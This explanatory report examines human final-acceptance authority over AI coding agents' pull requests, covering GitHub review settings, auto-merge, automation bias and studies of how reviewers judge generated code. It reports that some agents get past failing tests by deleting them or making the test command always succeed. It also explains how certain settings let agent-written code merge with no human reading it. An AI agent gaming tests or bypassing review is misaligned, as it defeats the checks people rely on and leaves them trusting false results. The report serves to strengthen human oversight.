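# Human final-acceptance authority over AI-proposed changes to working systems

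## How a proposed change reaches a working system and where a person can stop it

Final acceptance authority is the formal power to decide whether a proposed change to a working system takes effect. In software, whoever held this power used to judge work written by another person. Many changes now come from coding agents, AI systems that edit code, run commands and submit the result with little step-by-step direction. A person often still makes the final decision, but sometimes that decision is only a formality.

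Most teams keep their code in a shared repository and change it through pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a person or an agent submits for review before it joins the shared code. Accepting the change is called merging it. (Engineers at Meta call a pull request a diff and say they "land" it.) Before a change is merged, it goes through code review, in which someone other than the author reads it.

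### What code review was for

Code review is older than coding agents. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) traces it to code inspection, a heavier practice with structured meetings and fixed roles such as moderator and reviewer. In the modern form, reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises, until the reviewers accept the change or someone closes it. Besides finding defects, teams used review to improve code, pass on knowledge, keep one another aware of changes, and share ownership so that more than one person could look after each piece.

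*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers at Meta hold to higher standards when they know peers will examine their work. It also describes review as a main way for them to coordinate in one very large shared codebase.

Much of this assumes a person on each side of the review. When a reviewer explains to a colleague why a change is dangerous, someone who will still be on the team next month learns from it, but the same explanation to an agent may fix the change without teaching anyone. Newman and colleagues surveyed 322 developers at a large software company. Half agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28% disagreed. These are impressions, not measurements of learning, but they suggest that agents weaken review as a way to spread knowledge more than as a way to find defects.

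### From request to running system

In a hypothetical case, a payment service sends a charge to a bank and gives up if the bank doesn't answer within five seconds. Customers complain about failed payments, so a developer asks a coding agent to make the service retry up to three times. The change is perhaps ten lines long, but it can cause a customer to be charged twice. A bank that answered too slowly may still have taken the money, and a second attempt can then take it again unless both attempts carry the same identifying key and the bank discards duplicates.

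The agent starts by editing a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code unchanged. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, only people with write access to the repository can start the platform's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, and it can push its edits to only one branch. Before it finishes, the agent also scans its code for security faults and has an automated reviewer check it. The developer can stop the change at this stage by abandoning the branch, which wastes some computing time and the effort put into the request.

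Copilot cloud agent then opens a pull request as a draft. It cannot mark the draft ready for review, so a person has to do that. The record lists Copilot as author and the developer as co-author, and links to a log of the agent's session. Closing the pull request still takes little effort, although colleagues may have seen it by now and started to count on it.

The next step is continuous integration (CI), the automated builds and tests that run on each proposed change. By default, the tests do not start on Copilot's work until someone with write access clicks a button that permits only the test run, because the test machinery may hold passwords and access tokens that bad code could misuse. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) likens Copilot to an outside contributor to an open source project. Waiting for approval slows feedback, and since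 March 2026 administrators have been able to turn off the requirement.

A failing test can block the retry change without anyone refusing it, provided the team has made passing that test a condition of merging. This works only if the test exposes the problem. If the agent wrote a test in which the bank times out once and then answers, the code passes and the double charge never comes up. Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, warns in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* that some agents get past a failing test by deleting it or by altering the command so that it always reports success. She advises reviewers to look at changes to the tests before the application code, and to block anything that weakens the tests without an explicit justification.

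Then a human reviewer reads the change. She can approve it, comment, or formally request changes. If she requests changes, the agent revises quickly, but she has to read the code again while the developer waits and customers' payments keep failing. If she approves, a person or software merges the change. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes auto-merge, in which the platform merges as soon as the required reviews and checks are in place. With Agent Merge, a newer feature in the Copilot app, the agent reads the pull request, fixes whatever is blocking it and merges it as soon as the rules allow. So if a reviewer approves the retry rule on Friday afternoon, assuming that somebody will hold it until Monday, her approval may release it before then.

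Merged code may not be running yet. Meta's engineers typically release a change in stages, beginning with a "canary", a small share of machines or users that gets the new version first. GitHub also lets a team require approval at this point. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers for a deployment, which then waits until one of them approves. The team can bar whoever started the deployment from approving it, and can delay it by between one minute and thirty days. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. Stopping a change at this point keeps it from reaching customers, but the shared code already contains it and other people may have built on it.

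Once the new version is live, engineers watch logs and other measurements and can revert the change (undo it after the merge). This is a poor safeguard for the retry rule, because failed payments fall, which looks like an improvement, and the double charges only turn up days later as complaints. Reverting the change removes the ten lines of code but does not refund the customers who were charged twice.

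A change gets harder to stop at nearly every step, while the evidence for judging it gets better. When the reviewer decides, refusing the change is still fairly easy, but she has only the code, the test results and her own knowledge of the system. She would learn more from the canary and the live service, but by then a mistake would already be affecting customers.

### Settings that give a refusal force

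On an unprotected branch, anyone with write access can add code even if a reviewer objects. Administrators can prevent this by protecting the branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main tool, a rule that code may enter only through a pull request with a set number of approvals from people with write access. Under this rule, a formal request for changes also blocks the merge, and the platform returns an error to anyone who attempts it.

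These rules have two gaps. Administrators are exempt unless someone applies the rules to them as well. If a reviewer who asked for changes is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, so a reviewer may wrongly believe that she can veto a change. The second gap remains unless the team limits who may dismiss reviews.

How much a required approval is worth also depends on who may give it. A team can list code owners, the people or groups responsible for particular files, in a file named CODEOWNERS. The platform then asks the owners for a review whenever a pull request touches their files, and administrators can make an owner's approval compulsory. For the payment service this would put the retry rule in front of someone who knows how the bank behaves. The details in GitHub's *About code owners* leave room for accidents:

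- If several owners share a file, one approval from any of them is enough.
- GitHub skips a line with a syntax error, so a typing mistake can leave the payment code without an owner.
- The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner of its own, since otherwise a pull request could change who has to approve.

Rulesets, a newer alternative to branch protection, allow finer control. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, an administrator can require approvals from up to 15 teams, each for its own set of files, and set the number required from each team between zero and ten. A team set to zero appears on the pull request, but its approval is not required.

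Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose the reviewer approves the retry rule and the agent then pushes another commit (a saved batch of edits) that raises the number of attempts from three to ten. Unless the team has chosen otherwise, her approval still stands and now covers code she never saw. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open source security foundation, warns that a bug could slip in after approval or an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. Teams can prevent this with a setting that cancels approvals when the proposed changes are modified. GitHub records the exact changes the reviewer approved, and if they later differ, someone has to approve again.

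A milder setting requires only that someone other than the last person to push has approved the latest version. Large pull requests then don't need a full new round of approvals, though GitHub recommends cancelling earlier approvals to teams that worry about hijacked pull requests. The choice matters more with agents than it did with people. When a reviewer leaves a comment asking Copilot for a change, Copilot by default pushes the new commits straight to the branch under review, and Agent Merge may rewrite code shortly before merging to make a failed test pass. If a team uses neither setting, the code that goes live can easily differ from the code a person approved.

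Under the current rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a change, her approval of the resulting pull request does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. Otherwise, a rule meant to involve two people would involve only one. This restriction applies only in repositories that require approvals. In others, the developer can ask for the retry rule, glance at it and merge it alone.

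The other reviewer no longer has to be a person. By default, comments from Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer, do not count as approvals. In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026), GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the required number, for a whole organisation or only for chosen file paths. The feature is in public preview, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. The announcement makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. Unless GitHub blocks that combination elsewhere, a team that requires one approval, turns this feature on and uses auto-merge could have an agent write the retry rule and an automated reviewer approve it, with nobody reading it before it merges. Whether a required approval means that a person has read the change now depends on the settings.

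### Formal authority and effective control

Even perfect settings guarantee only that a refusal will stop the change. But effective control, as used here, means that the person with final acceptance authority can stop the change by refusing it, is able to judge it, has time to judge it, and can refuse without unacceptable consequences. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others are met.

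A reviewer may have the power to block the retry rule but have joined the payments team only last week. She sees ten tidy lines of code and a passing test. She does not know how the bank treats duplicate charges, or that the company had to refund hundreds of customers after a similar change two years ago. Griffiths describes a coding agent as a contributor with "zero context about your incident history" and says the reviewer's real job is to supply that context. This reviewer has no more of it than the agent does, so she has no way of knowing that she should block the change.

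Even a reviewer with ten years on the team may not have time to review every change carefully. Griffiths's plan for reviewing an agent's pull request takes ten minutes, including three to trace the most important logic from input to output. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the median developer reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. At ten minutes each, that is 36 to 60 pull requests a week, with no extra time for a hard one. If agents submit more than that per reviewer, the team has to add reviewers, read less carefully or let changes wait.

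The last condition concerns how refusing a change affects the reviewer herself, as distinct from how a delay affects the payment service. If blocking the change means explaining to a manager why a promised fix missed its date, she may approve something she would have sent back in a quieter week, even though she has the same authority in both weeks.

Philosophers drew a similar distinction in the debate over weapon systems that select and attack targets by themselves. Many states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a theory of it and argue that a human presence "in the loop" is not enough. A person may be able to affect some parts of a process but not those that matter most morally, or may have too little information or too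 few options. They borrow an example from earlier writers, of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A person may also lack the capacity to respond properly, or misunderstand what the system can do.

Their own account sets two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes a fuller wording of the tracing condition from the same paper, which adds that this human must have a proper moral understanding of the system's actions.

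The four conditions of effective control apply to one person and one decision, whereas tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, including the people who built it. A well-designed process that merges harmless changes automatically might satisfy tracking and tracing even though no one reviews the individual changes. Conversely, a reviewer might have effective control over the retry rule even if the agent that wrote it responds badly to the reasons its users care about, but she would have to refuse often. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definitions of tracking and tracing also leave out the consequences a person faces for saying no, which is a large omission for someone reviewing a colleague's project under a deadline. Elsewhere in the literature, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* does list limited knowledge, short decision times,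 and biases caused by how a system presents its information among the reasons an operator in the loop may lack control.

The best-known bias of this kind is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers identified it in aviation and healthcare long before coding agents existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They separated two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer stops looking for double charges because the automated review reported no problems. In a commission error, a person wrongly follows the machine's recommendation, as when the reviewer has doubts about the retries but approves them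 because Copilot rated the pull request ready. Every Copilot code review has included such a rating since September 2026.

The clearest evidence of how strong the effect can be comes from medicine. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. These figures cannot be applied directly to code, but the clinicians accepted the wrong diagnoses despite having the authority to overrule the machine and the training to read the electrocardiogram themselves.

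## What reviewers need to know before accepting generated code

A reviewer cannot follow every path through a change, so she decides how closely to read it partly from what she knows about its author. She may skim a ten-line change to a bank connection's timeout and ask one question if it comes from the engineer who built the connection, but she will probably read the same lines twice if they come from someone who joined last week.

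Reviewers judged changes partly by who wrote them before coding agents existed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which Tsay and colleagues (2014) found that an author's earlier dealings with a project, and social ties to its maintainers (the people who look after it), raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Some of that may have been favouritism, but an author's record carries information. Someone who has worked on a subsystem for years has seen it fail and can usually explain why a change takes the form it does. The reviewer also learns something if the explanation is vague.

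The effort behind a submission used to be another clue for reviewers. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes how this worked at Apache DataFusion, an open source project. Newcomers had to learn the code, the programming language and the project's procedures before they could open a pull request, so Lamb took a submission as a sign of commitment and felt obliged to review it. Now a short prompt to an agent can produce a similar submission. One account opened twelve pull requests in under three hours, and Lamb doubts that anyone paid much attention to work submitted that quickly. He still sees a lot of generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom rather than the cause.

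Clear writing and tidy code are now less reliable signs that a change is correct. It used to be hard to describe a change well without understanding it, but an agent can describe a wrong change as fluently as a right one. Its tests can also repeat the mistake in its code, like the earlier test of the retry rule that did not cover the double charge.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory of review from practitioners' comments, quotes one who thinks reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". Another finds AI-generated code harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". A reviewer can usually find out what a colleague meant a change to do and check the code against that, but with an agent's change she may first have to work out what the code is for. Both comments are opinions, and nobody timed the reviews.

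A reviewer may not know that an agent wrote the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that open source maintainers had flagged as "slop", meaning generated work of low quality and little value. The submitters had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases, though disclosure may be more common among submitters whose work nobody flags. Maintainers mostly gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request. The reasons they did give ranged from concrete ones, such as a failed build, to vague ones, such as "looks AI to me".

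### Correct changes and reviewable changes

A change can be correct, meaning that it does what it should and breaks nothing else, without a reviewer being able to confirm this with reasonable effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) defines reviewability as the extent to which a pull request provides enough context, evidence, scope control and accountable human engagement for reviewers to spend their effort productively.

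An agent might rewrite forty files without introducing a fault, but if it doesn't explain what it did, a reviewer could need days to confirm that the code is correct. An unfinished thirty-line change that states its purpose and lists its open questions may be easy to review even if it is wrong in places. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, testing or ownership unresolved.

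A reviewer has good grounds to refuse a change, even a correct one, if the submitter has given her no practical way to tell whether it contains a bug. A reviewer who thinks she must find a bug before she can refuse will tend to approve whatever she doesn't understand.

### What 239 practitioners said they require

Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries and reported the results in two papers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines when an AI-authored change deserves a reviewer's time, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines trust and evidence. Both papers start from 261 responses, discard the same 22, and give the same ethics approval number and identical figures for nationality and experience. Because they report one survey, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

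To recruit respondents, the researchers collected 516 email addresses of people who had reviewed code in repositories with known agent activity, and 3,357 addresses of developers from 133 Apache projects and 49 other established projects on GitHub. They also advertised the survey on LinkedIn, which makes it impossible to calculate a response rate. Almost half of the respondents (49.4%) had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part.

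For most of the comparisons, each respondent answered a question about changes written by people and then the same question, or nearly the same, about changes generated mainly by AI. Comparing each person's two answers removes differences between strict and lenient reviewers. But the answers are self-reports, and the researchers did not watch anyone review code. The question about human-written changes also always came first, on the same page as the one about AI, which may have prompted some people to look for a difference.

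Of the respondents, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human ones, 24.3% reported the same trust and 10.9% reported more. The share with high or very high initial trust was 52.7% for human changes and 15.5% for AI-authored ones. Years of development or reviewing experience made no significant difference.

They also relied on different cues for human and AI-authored changes. For human changes, 77.9% considered the author's track record and 72.5% the author's familiarity with the subsystem. For AI-authored changes, the most common cues were the size of the change (57.7%, compared with 45.0% for human changes) and the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent (57.5%). Only 32.3% considered the reputation of the AI tool, which may be too few. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents in real projects and finds that, on several measures,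 code quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. Knowing which agent wrote the code might therefore help a reviewer as much as knowing that an agent wrote it.

Most respondents (61.1%) said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes than for human ones, while 27.6% required about the same and 11.3% less. Rahman and colleagues also asked what most often convinces reviewers that they have checked enough to approve. For human changes, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41.0%), ahead of the reviewer's own reasoning through all the critical cases (28.5%). For AI-authored changes, more chose their own reasoning (55.2%) than tests (23.8%).

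When checking difficult logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI-authored changes, compared with 52.1% for human-authored ones. A test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough to justify approval, particularly if the agent wrote the test. It is harder to explain why fewer respondents said they simulate the logic in their heads for AI-authored changes (46.2%, compared with 56.4%), even though more said their own reasoning decides approval. Perhaps they reason with the help of running code, or by rewriting part of the logic themselves, which 20.5% reported for AI-authored changes and 11.1% for human-authored ones. Some may also have described how they would like to review code instead of how they do.

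The researchers then described a situation in which part of a change is probably fine but the reviewer doesn't have time to verify it. For human changes, 19.4% said they would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for AI-authored changes. The share who would approve and write down the doubt fell from 19.8% to 5.5%, and the share who would ask for a specific piece of evidence fell from 44.7% to 28.7%.

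Unresolved doubts would seldom get through if reviewers behaved like this, but they may not. Duma and colleagues (2026), whose work *Merged, Not Measured* also cites, found that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. The survey's respondents may not work on those projects, but a standard that people report is only weak evidence of what happens to the average change. Experiments that vary only whether a change is labeled as human or AI have also had mixed results.

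Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes approval harder, 158 said AI-authored changes were harder to approve. The most common reason, given in 40.5% of those 158 answers, was that generated code misses project context, such as business rules or undocumented constraints. Unclear intent came up in 29.7%, and code that looks right but is wrong in 29.1%. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents also described a blunter tone towards AI-authored work and more worry about who would own it.

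Many respondents put changes off before reading them properly. A vague or generic AI-generated description leads 64.9% to defer or skip an AI-authored pull request, and a very large change that hasn't been split into parts leads 51.0% to do so. In judging whether a newcomer's AI-authored change is credible, 82.4% gave great weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me". Only 23.4% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. Test evidence and professional responses are harder to fake with a single prompt, although an agent can also draft a polite reply.

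### Which kinds of change lose the most trust

Another set of questions covered eight types of change. Respondents had to assume that CI had passed and say how likely they were to accept each change without asking for further explanation. The percentages below are for respondents who chose "likely" or "very likely". The last two columns count the respondents who rated the AI version lower or higher than the human one.

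| Type of change | Accept if human-written | Accept if AI-generated | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 96 | 24 |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 120 | 33 |
| Test additions | 79.5% | 61.5% | 81 | 39 |
| Refactor with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 146 | 21 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 129 | 23 |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% | 117 | 15 |
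| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 41 | 11 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 95 | 18 |

Willingness to accept a change without an explanation drops most for refactors when the author is an AI agent instead of a person. This makes sense because a refactor is supposed to reorganise code without changing its behaviour on any input, and tests try only some inputs. When the author is human, the reviewer may rely on the author's record for the rest. The drop for security code is small because hardly anyone would accept an unexplained change from a person either, not because people trust agents with it.

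Rahman and colleagues call these differences upper bounds on the effect of authorship. The question about AI-generated changes emphasized the need for human explanation more than the question about human changes did, and it always came second. Either difference could have lowered the AI ratings among people who had no particular distrust of AI. If so, authorship accounts for only part of the gap between 146 and 21. The researchers did not vary the wording or the order, so the size of that part is unknown.

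### A refactor that passes its tests

Suppose the payment service from the earlier example also calculates sales tax, at 7.5%. The existing code works out the tax on each line of an invoice, rounds it to the nearest cent and adds up the results. A developer asks an agent to simplify this. The agent's version adds up the prices first, calculates the tax once and rounds at the end. The agent describes the change as simpler code with no change in behaviour. Every existing test passes, and so do two new ones the agent wrote.

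The tests use items that cost $10 and $20. The old code adds 75 cents and $1.50 to get $2.25. The new code takes 7.5% of $30, which is also $2.25. The tests run every line of the new function, so a coverage report shows 100%.

Suppose a pull request is described as leaving behavior unchanged, but it rounds a 7.5% tax once per invoice instead of once per item. A customer buys three items at 99 cents each. The old code rounds the tax on each item from 7.425 cents to 7 and charges 21 cents in total. The new code takes 7.5% of $2.97, gets 22.275 cents and charges 22. The invoice still prints 7 cents beside each item, so it no longer adds up. The reviewer should refuse the change because it doesn't match its description and because the company's accounting software may reject every invoice that doesn't balance, even if a cent hardly matters to the customer.

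A test with three 99-cent items would expose the fault, because the old code passes it and the new code fails. In GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, Griffiths advises reviewers to require a new test that fails on the old behaviour. That is good advice for a bug fix, since it shows that the fix does something. A refactor instead needs a test that passes both before and after the change, with inputs for which the two versions might give different results.

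The reviewer may not think of 99-cent items. Running last month's invoices through both versions and comparing the totals would catch the fault without anyone having to guess where it is. The old function's commit history could also help, if an earlier message records that the accountants asked for rounding on each line. The agent may have had access to that message and not used it.

The reviewer does not have to do any of this herself. She can send the pull request back and ask for a comparison of the old and new totals, even if she hasn't noticed the missing cent. If the submitter supplies it, anyone on the team can see the error in the column of differences.

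### When maintainers judge code that has passed its tests

The invoice example is invented, but METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, has measured how often maintainers would reject code that passes automated tests. Its March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open source projects. An agent tries to fix each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests, most of which had passed the grader, and said whether they would merge each one.

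They also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their verdicts are quite noisy, and a raw acceptance rate would make the agents look worse than they were. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score would be 50%. The human changes they rejected were mostly near misses, since they rated about 85% of all the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to mergeable.

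After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automated grader did, compared with 35 points lower without the correction. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the issue.

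METR also expressed the gap in task length. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when the automated grader judges the work, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when maintainers judge it. The exact lengths are uncertain because the benchmark contains a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable. It also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw the same issue again, and found no sign of either.

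General distrust of AI is a less likely explanation for these refusals than for the survey answers, because the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They may still have guessed, since generated code can have a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a human change that the project had merged. The agents were also at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas the human changes had already gone through review once. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. However, it made the agents' task easier by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

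The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Their rejection rate is a poor guide to the agents of December 2026. The difference between the two standards should last longer, because a test suite checks only what someone wrote into it, however good the agent is.

A newer benchmark is meant to measure directly whether code is fit to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) describes tasks that more than 20 open source developers built from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the maintainers divided their criteria into "blockers", which would stop a merge, and lesser faults such as poor readability. A blocker can be an incorrect result, slow code or a change that goes beyond the task.

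In METR's study, a maintainer looked at each change. FrontierCode grades changes with tests, written rubrics and other automated checks, based on standards its maintainers wrote down beforehand. This allows many more models to be graded, but the checks can miss a fault that no maintainer foresaw, as ordinary tests can. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how the industry measures such agents.

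### Duplicated code and what reviewers notice

Some faults are hard to see because they lie outside the lines the reviewer is reading. An agent that needs to round an amount of money may write a new function even though the project already has one. The new function works, and the tests pass. Later, somebody corrects a mistake in the original without knowing there is a copy.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure this in 617 pull requests from crewAI, a Python project with many agent contributions. Software turned every function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the function does. The researchers compared each new function with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity they found for the pull request:

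redundancy of a pull request = the largest value of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here f is any new function, g is any existing one, v(f) and v(g) are their embeddings, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers excluded functions that their tool detected as only moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

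The agents' average score was almost twice as high as people's. The score reflects only the closest match in each pull request, so it does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicate. Both averages are far from 1, and they come from a single repository. More conventional measures, such as code complexity and lines added, hardly differed between agents and people.

Huang and colleagues studied reviewers' reactions in a larger set of 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects, using a language model to classify the emotion in human reviewers' comments. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on human changes, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers infer that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, so duplication builds up unnoticed.

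That goes further than the researchers' data, since they did not measure whether reviewers approved the changes more readily or whether anyone had spotted the duplicates. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier, which learned from general English, may misread technical discussion. A reviewer might also write calmly about an agent's mistake because there is no colleague to be annoyed with. GitHub's guide wrongly cites the paper as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. The guide's advice to search the project for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function is still sound, and the search takes little time.

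Tracking changes after they are merged gives a better idea of what reviewers miss. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compares them with human ones from the same repositories. The agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10 in every 100 human pull requests needed one, about 15 in every 100 agent pull requests would. At the time of the merge, the agents' changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as those that did not. Within a repository, the clearest warning sign was the number of commits in the pull request.

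## Whether an AI label changes the reviewer's verdict

Most practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they ask for more evidence when an AI wrote a change. A provenance label, which tells the reviewer whether a person or an AI produced the change, should therefore prompt extra care. Researchers have tested this in several experiments, and the results depend a good deal on whether they measured what reviewers accepted, how reviewers rated the author, or where reviewers looked.

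### Separating the label from the code

Acceptance rates from real projects can't settle the question. Suppose maintainers accept 80% of the pull requests that people write and 60% of those that agents write. The maintainers may distrust agents, or the agents' code may be worse, or both. If A(code, label) is the share of reviewers who accept a piece of code under a given label, the gap has two parts:

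A(AI code, AI label) − A(human code, human label)

= [A(AI code, AI label) − A(AI code, human label)]

\+ [A(AI code, human label) − A(human code, human label)]

The first bracket is the effect of the label with the code held fixed, and the second is the effect of the code with the label held fixed. If reviewers would accept 65% of the agents' code when told that a colleague wrote it, the label accounts for 5 points of the 20-point gap and the code for the other 15. That 65% is never available from real projects, because nobody routinely passes off an agent's work as a colleague's. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each change, so their verdicts in effect measured the second bracket. To measure the first, an experiment must hold the code fixed and vary only what reviewers are told about its origin.

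A reviewer cannot judge the same code a second time without being influenced by the first. Experimenters therefore either show the code to different people under each label, which requires many participants, or rotate the labels across several pieces of code, so that each person sees both labels but never on the same code. Rotation cancels out differences between strict and lenient reviewers, but it gives participants more chance to guess what the experiment is about.

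### Accepting and rejecting revisions

The oldest of these experiments predates coding agents. Rahman and colleagues report that Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine, and recorded their eye movements and brain activity as they decided whether to accept them. The students accepted the pull requests attributed to a machine less often, though the association was small. The "machine" was an automated repair tool of the time, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

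Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and more recent test in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They had 385 developers review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a rewrite of particular lines offered in response to a reviewer's comment. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer can accept such a revision with a single click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI, and showed different combinations to different participants.

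Singh and colleagues also took account of whether the revision was correct. A label that made reviewers reject more of everything would stop more bad code but also throw away more good code, and the acceptance rate alone would not distinguish this from better judgement. They therefore counted over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) separately from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one).

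The label had no statistically supported effect on either outcome. Reviewers did accept incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This result passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which supports the direction of the effect but not any particular size. The researchers found no statistically supported evidence that the effect of complexity depended on the label. This last result is the weakest because the 385 people were split across four combinations of label and complexity, with about 96 in each, and an interaction between two factors is harder to detect than the effect of either factor alone.

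Singh and colleagues had predicted the effect of complexity, reasoning that complex code uses up a reviewer's attention and leaves her less certain, so she relies more on whatever suggestion she is given. In the payment service, a reviewer can work through a ten-line retry rule and notice the double charge. If the same rule ran through several nested conditions in three functions, she might lose track halfway and would then welcome a tidy suggested correction, whoever had written it. Her mistake would come from the difficulty of following the code, which an AI label doesn't reduce.

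### Switching after a false disclosure

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found an effect of the label by letting participants decide first and then telling them each patch's origin. The participants were 111 master's students from universities in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and 14 professionals from three companies. Each person studied four real vulnerabilities in open source Java projects. One let a specially made ZIP archive write files outside the intended folder, and two others could trap a program in an endless loop.

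For each vulnerability, participants compared two patches, chose the better one and explained why. GPT-4o had written one patch in every pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. Both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that they fixed the problem. After participants chose, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Half the time the chosen patch was labeled as the human's, and half the time as the AI's. The researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

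The researchers excluded people who withheld permission to use their answers or failed most of the attention checks, which left 93 participants and 372 decisions.

| Group | Switched after hearing that their choice was human-made | Switched after hearing that their choice was AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Students (79) | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals (14) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
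| All (93) | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The odds of switching were about three times as high when the chosen patch carried the AI label: (32/154) ÷ (12/174) ≈ 3.01.

The deception makes these numbers informative. An AI wrote both patches in each pair, and the researchers balanced the attributions across vulnerabilities and participants, so no difference between human and generated code can explain the gap. Ordinary second thoughts are also a weak explanation, because they should occur under either label and the 6.5% presumably includes them. Iannone and colleagues are more cautious and say they cannot rule out that participants simply looked again and reconsidered. But hearing that an AI wrote the patch might have prompted that second look, in which case the label still caused the switch, through closer reading instead of prejudice.

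There was no comparison group that chose again without being told anything about origin, so nobody knows how many people would have switched anyway. Some of the gap of almost 11 percentage points may come from people keeping their first choice because they saw the word "human", and some from people switching because they saw "AI".

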